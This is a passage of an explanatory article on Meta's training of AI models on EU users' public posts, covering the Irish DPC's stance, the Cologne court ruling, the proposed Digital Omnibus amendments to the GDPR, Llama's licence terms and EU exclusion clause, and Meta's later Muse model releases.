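### Training goes ahead in May 2025

After the opinion, Meta reassessed its plan and gave the DPC new documents, which set 27 May 2025 as the start date for training. The DPC collected comments from the other authorities and made recommendations, and on 21 May it published a list of Meta's changes. Meta had improved the objection form, kept it open for over a year, and notified all users in 2024 and 2025. It had told users how to make all their public posts private to keep them out of the training. It had also added de-identification and filters on the training data and the models' output, and had updated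 its risk assessments. The DPC required Meta to evaluate these safeguards in a report, expected in October 2025.

Observers disagreed about what the DPC had decided. Agence Europe described it as approval in its headline, *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training* (Stieffatre). ICLE, an American think tank, read the statement more cautiously in *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, as implying that the DPC did not object. noyb said it had heard of no "green light" and accused the authorities of telling users to protect themselves instead of ruling on the law. The DPC's statement best fits ICLE's reading, because the DPC welcomed the improvements without finding the training lawful.

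Authorities in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg had warned users about the training in April, Euronews reported. After the DPC's statement, Hamburg's authority sent Meta a "hearing letter", the first step towards an urgent measure of its own. ICLE thought that German officials might be trying to overrule the DPC. Five months after the EDPB had agreed on common criteria, two authorities still differed over how to apply them to the same plan, which is better evidence for the letter's complaint than anything its signatories had cited.

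On 23 May, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused an injunction sought by the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia. After a preliminary examination, the judges held that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. They found no milder method that would have worked equally well, and gave weight to the fact that the posts were public and that users could object or make them private. They also read the ban on using sensitive data narrowly, because Meta was not seeking out such data about particular people. Hamburg dropped its procedure a few days later.

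The ruling was a clear win for Meta and directly addressed noyb's central argument. But it came in interim proceedings, where judges decide quickly and on limited evidence, and it did not bind courts elsewhere in the EU. noyb was still threatening an injunction and a class action. It estimated Meta's possible liability at €200 billion by assuming that about 400 million users would each receive €500, so the figure is closer to a maximum than a forecast.

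No court or regulator had stopped Meta, so it could start on 27 May as planned. It had already launched its AI assistant in the EU by then, although it had said in June 2024 that the assistant would be second-rate without local data.

### No verdict from the DPC

The DPC does not appear to have published the October 2025 report or its own assessment of it. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises what the regulator disclosed in June 2026. Both Meta and LinkedIn had to improve transparency, use less data and protect under-18s better, but the DPC had "not yet approved or found compliant" either company's training. In 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's training of Grok but announced none into Meta's training.

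The way the Data Protection Commission (DPC) works partly explains this. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, through which the DPC tries to influence products before companies launch them. This process can get safeguards in place within months, but it produces no decision for a company to rely on or a critic to challenge. So after two years, neither Meta nor noyb has a ruling from the lead regulator on whether Meta's use of public posts is lawful.

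The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has been much firmer on private messages. Several companies had planned to train models on messages that their AI agents could read after users connected their email or chat accounts. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, the DPC announced that these companies, which it did not name, had promised not to do so. It said such training "is not compliant with the GDPR".

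### The Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers may settle the question of legitimate interest before the DPC does. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. The package would add an article on AI to the GDPR. The member states' governments agreed their version on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

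In that version, Article 88bis allows companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that providers often rely on this ground already, but that its use has been legally contested. The governments also chose to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

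noyb called the text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In its reading, any use of personal data in the context of AI would automatically be lawful, including data from decades ago and data about people who were never a company's customers. The governments had added references to the right to object and to companies' general duties, but noyb pointed out that these apply anyway. It also argued that the main winners would be American companies that already hold vast amounts of data, as few European ones have comparable data or capital.

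The claim that all such processing would become lawful probably goes too far. Legitimate interest under Article 6 includes weighing people's rights, and a reference to that article need not remove this step. noyb has a stronger case about who would gain most. The change would secure the legal basis Meta has used since 2024. It would also give the letter's signatories more than the "modern interpretation" they asked for, because it would change the text of the GDPR.

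The article is not yet law because the changes to the GDPR still need the European Parliament's agreement. A separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's political camps were far from agreement in early October. Cornelißen expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It must then negotiate a common text with the governments.

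## Was Meta offering Europe open-source AI?

Zuckerberg and Ek urged Europe to adopt open-source AI, by which they meant models whose weights are public under a "permissive licence". Llama's weights were public, and most developers could use them without paying. But Meta's licence set limits that the usual definition of open source forbids. From September 2024, Meta's terms also barred people and companies based in the EU from building on its multimodal models.

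### What Llama's licence allows

Meta released Llama 3.2 six days after the letter appeared. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) allows users to copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, which is far more than customers of a closed model get.

Llama's licence has conditions, however. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama version came out must ask Meta for a separate licence to use it, which Meta may refuse. Very few companies are that large, and several of them compete with Meta. Anyone who distributes a product built on Llama must display the words "Built with Llama". A user who sues Meta, claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property, loses the licence.

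Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also prohibits certain uses, including military work, unlicensed medical or legal practice and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity company, which may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid. The company could still use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid.

The Open Source Initiative does not allow an open-source licence to discriminate against groups of people or fields of activity. The user threshold breaks the first rule and the list of prohibited uses breaks the second. The organisation rejected the Llama 2 licence on these grounds in 2023, a year before Zuckerberg and Ek's essay. In October 2024, two months after the essay, it added a definition for AI, which also requires the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build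 a substantially equivalent system.

Meta defends its terms as a balance between openness and protection against misuse. On its FAQ page, Meta answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" by calling the licence a "bespoke commercial license", without saying yes or no. Elsewhere it describes the licence as permissive. Preventing misuse is a reasonable ground for forbidding work on weapons, even if the ban makes the licence less open. But it doesn't explain the 700-million-user threshold, which depends on a company's size and not on what the company does with the model.

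### Why the label matters in law

The AI Act gives developers of open-source models lighter duties. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and basic information about it, is exempt from the first two duties.

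This relief does not extend to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Constantin (2026) observed in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models. By Meta's own figures, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times the threshold. The open-source label was therefore more useful to Meta for its smaller models than for its best ones.

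On 10 April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to rule that models like Llama were not open source under the Act. Most were Social Democrats, but Greens, liberals, two conservatives and a member of the Left also signed. In *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), published by the Open Source Initiative, they wrote that such AI was "only free and open until a business wants to compete with them".

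Their first example was out of date. They wrote that Meta prohibited the use of Llama to train other AI systems, but according to Meta's FAQ that ban covered only Llama 2 and Llama 3. Meta has allowed such training since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. A developer who distributes a model trained with Llama's help must put "Llama" at the start of its name, which is an unusual demand to make of a competitor.

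They also overstated their second example, that anyone with a highly successful system based on Llama must negotiate a special licence. The Llama 3.2 licence requires this only of companies that had more than 700 million users when that version was released. A start-up that passed that number two years later could keep using Llama 3.2, though it would need Meta's permission to use any new version with the same clause.

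The complaint about training data was stronger. The members argued that without information about the data, small companies that build on a model cannot properly assess its risks for privacy, bias and copyright. Even an entirely permissive licence would not solve this, because it would give users rights over the weights but no information about how Meta produced them.

The Act's compulsory summaries have helped only partly. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave Meta's summary for its 2026 model Muse Spark a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness (*Muse Spark*, 2026). The section on user data, the subject of the privacy dispute, scored 86 per cent for transparency, compared with 56 per cent for data scraped from the web and 16 per cent for synthetic and other data. These marks measure how well Meta filled in the summary, not whether it used the data lawfully.

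In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that largely gave the members of Parliament what they wanted. For the exemption to apply, a licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely. Restrictions triggered by the number of users disqualify a licence, and that closely describes Llama's commercial threshold. The Commission accepted some of Meta's argument about misuse by allowing proportionate limits aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights, so parts of Meta's use policy might have passed.

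That same month Meta refused to sign the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back both frontier models and the European companies building on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed.

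Kaplan's complaint resembles the letter's, but it is harder to reconcile with a wish for certainty. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code. By refusing, the company gave up a recognised way of showing compliance and must persuade the regulator by other means. That choice makes sense if Meta thought the code's demands were worse than the uncertainty.

### The clause that excluded Europeans

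Meta carried out its July 2024 announcement about multimodal models in a paragraph at the end of Llama's use policy. The main licence for Llama 3.2 grants "worldwide" rights, but for the multimodal models the policy withholds those rights from people domiciled in the EU and from companies whose main place of business is there. The restriction does not apply to people who only use a finished product containing one of these models.

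Whether the clause applies depends on where a developer is based, not on where people use the product. The table applies the explanations in Meta's FAQ to a Berlin start-up and an American competitor.

| Who | What Meta's terms allow |
|---|---|
| A start-up based in Berlin | It may not build on the multimodal model |
| A firm based in the US | It may build on the model and sell the product in Berlin |
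| The US firm's customers in Berlin | They may use the product |
| Developers in the US firm's own Berlin office | They may work with the model |
| An affiliated company based in Berlin | It may not help develop or distribute the product |
| A Berlin resident employed by the US firm | They may use the model at work but not for private projects |

This was milder for American companies than the July announcement had suggested, since Axios had reported that they might be unable to sell such products in Europe. But it put European developers, who could not use the free model, at a serious disadvantage to foreign competitors who could use it in Europe. It also weakened the essay's argument about control, because a German hospital could buy an American product containing the model but could not download the model and adapt it to its own records.

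The privacy dispute that Meta blamed does not explain the clause well. The GDPR applies in Norway, yet a company in Oslo may use the models because Norway is not in the EU. The GDPR also covers an American company that offers services to people in Berlin. If the law made these models too risky for a Berlin start-up to adapt, it isn't obvious why an American firm could safely sell them there. Meta may have wanted to limit its own legal exposure as a supplier to European developers, but it gave no reason in the clause.

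In Llama 3.2, the exclusion left Europeans with two small text-only models. Every Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, was multimodal, so Meta withheld the whole generation from European developers. The letter to Virkkunen, dated five days after the release, did not mention the exclusion, although it was the restriction that affected Europeans most directly.

### Did Europe's AI products depend on European posts?

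In 2024 Meta kept its AI assistant out of Europe, saying it lacked Europeans' posts to train on. But X and LinkedIn were offering AI features there without training on Europeans' posts, and Meta soon did the same.

Meta brought a version of Meta AI to its Ray-Ban glasses in France, Italy and Spain in November 2024. In March 2025 it began adding the assistant to WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and Messenger in 41 European countries. Europeans got a text chat in six languages, without the image generation available in the United States. Meta had not trained the model behind the chat on EU users' posts, and did not start doing so until the end of May.

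So the missing posts did not prevent a launch, but they may have made the product worse, as Fratta had argued. The limited features could also support Meta's view that regulation was delaying the more advanced ones, but that is an argument about legal risk, not about whether a model knows enough about Europe.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta's commitment to openness soon weakened. In July 2025, less than a year after the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted that it was available only through Meta's own services and, for selected users, a private API. No European regulator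 had forced Meta to withhold the weights, and American developers could not download the model either.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that the best protection against concentrated power was to distribute very capable AI widely, and promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Unlike the 2024 essay, which appealed to Europe, the new one does not mention Europe and is about keeping the United States ahead of rivals such as China.

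Zuckerberg still complained about restrictions on training data, but now about American ones. He wrote that US laboratories had to comply with many restrictions that foreign laboratories escaped, and asked the US government to reduce them. He also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 had forbidden this practice.

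Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important but disagreed about Meta's place in it. As Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Lane argued that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

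On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a good laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model, distilled from Muse, that accepts text, images and video. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the required notices. The licence has no user threshold, list of forbidden uses or exclusion by country. NVIDIA's page for the model, *Muse Glimmer* (2026), lists the deployment area as "Global". The licence therefore allows the Berlin start-up that could not use Llama 4 to build on Glimmer.

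The programmer Simon Willison welcomed Muse Glimmer's "clean" licence after the "janky" Llama ones in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026). Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a British association for open technology, called it a "true open source licence without any commercial restrictions". But she added that the model was not fully open source, because Meta had released the weights without the training data, code and other components, according to *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026). Glimmer therefore meets the 2024 essay's definition of open-source AI, which Llama arguably did not, but not the Open Source Initiative's.

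By then Europeans could choose from other open multimodal models. On MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images, Hugging Face published scores of 74 for Glimmer, 73 for Google's Gemma 4 and 75 for Qwen3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The three models are similar in size. When other companies offer models that are about as good, Europe still has access to open multimodal AI even if one company refuses to license its models there. The letter's signatories had feared that Europe would be cut off.

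Meta also promised to open its most advanced model then on the market, Muse Spark 1.2, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. It did so on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a multimodal model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta ran it on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory, so a small company could run it, but not on an ordinary laptop.

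The licence is less generous than Glimmer's. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reported that developers may adapt the model and include it in their own software without a fee. A company that sells access to it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Meta again requires a label and bars military and critical infrastructure uses. Neither Meta's announcement nor Riley's account mentions an exclusion for the EU. One of the hosting companies Meta named at the launch, Nebius, has its headquarters in Amsterdam. This is only weak evidence that the old clause is gone, because a host of that size would probably need its own agreement with Meta anyway.

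Meta's best models remain closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the company was keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. The Next Web argued in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) that the AI Act's exemption rewards this split. The argument is plausible for Glimmer, whose licence probably qualifies, but less convincing for Muse Spark Open, because the Commission's guidelines also disqualify licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses.

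Meta has meanwhile resumed launching multimodal products in the EU. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives 7 July 2026 as the date it placed its image generator, Muse Image, on the EU market. On 7 December it launched Muse in the EU. Muse is an agent that can carry out tasks across a user's connected accounts. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026), users choose what the agent may read, and a separate setting controls whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models.
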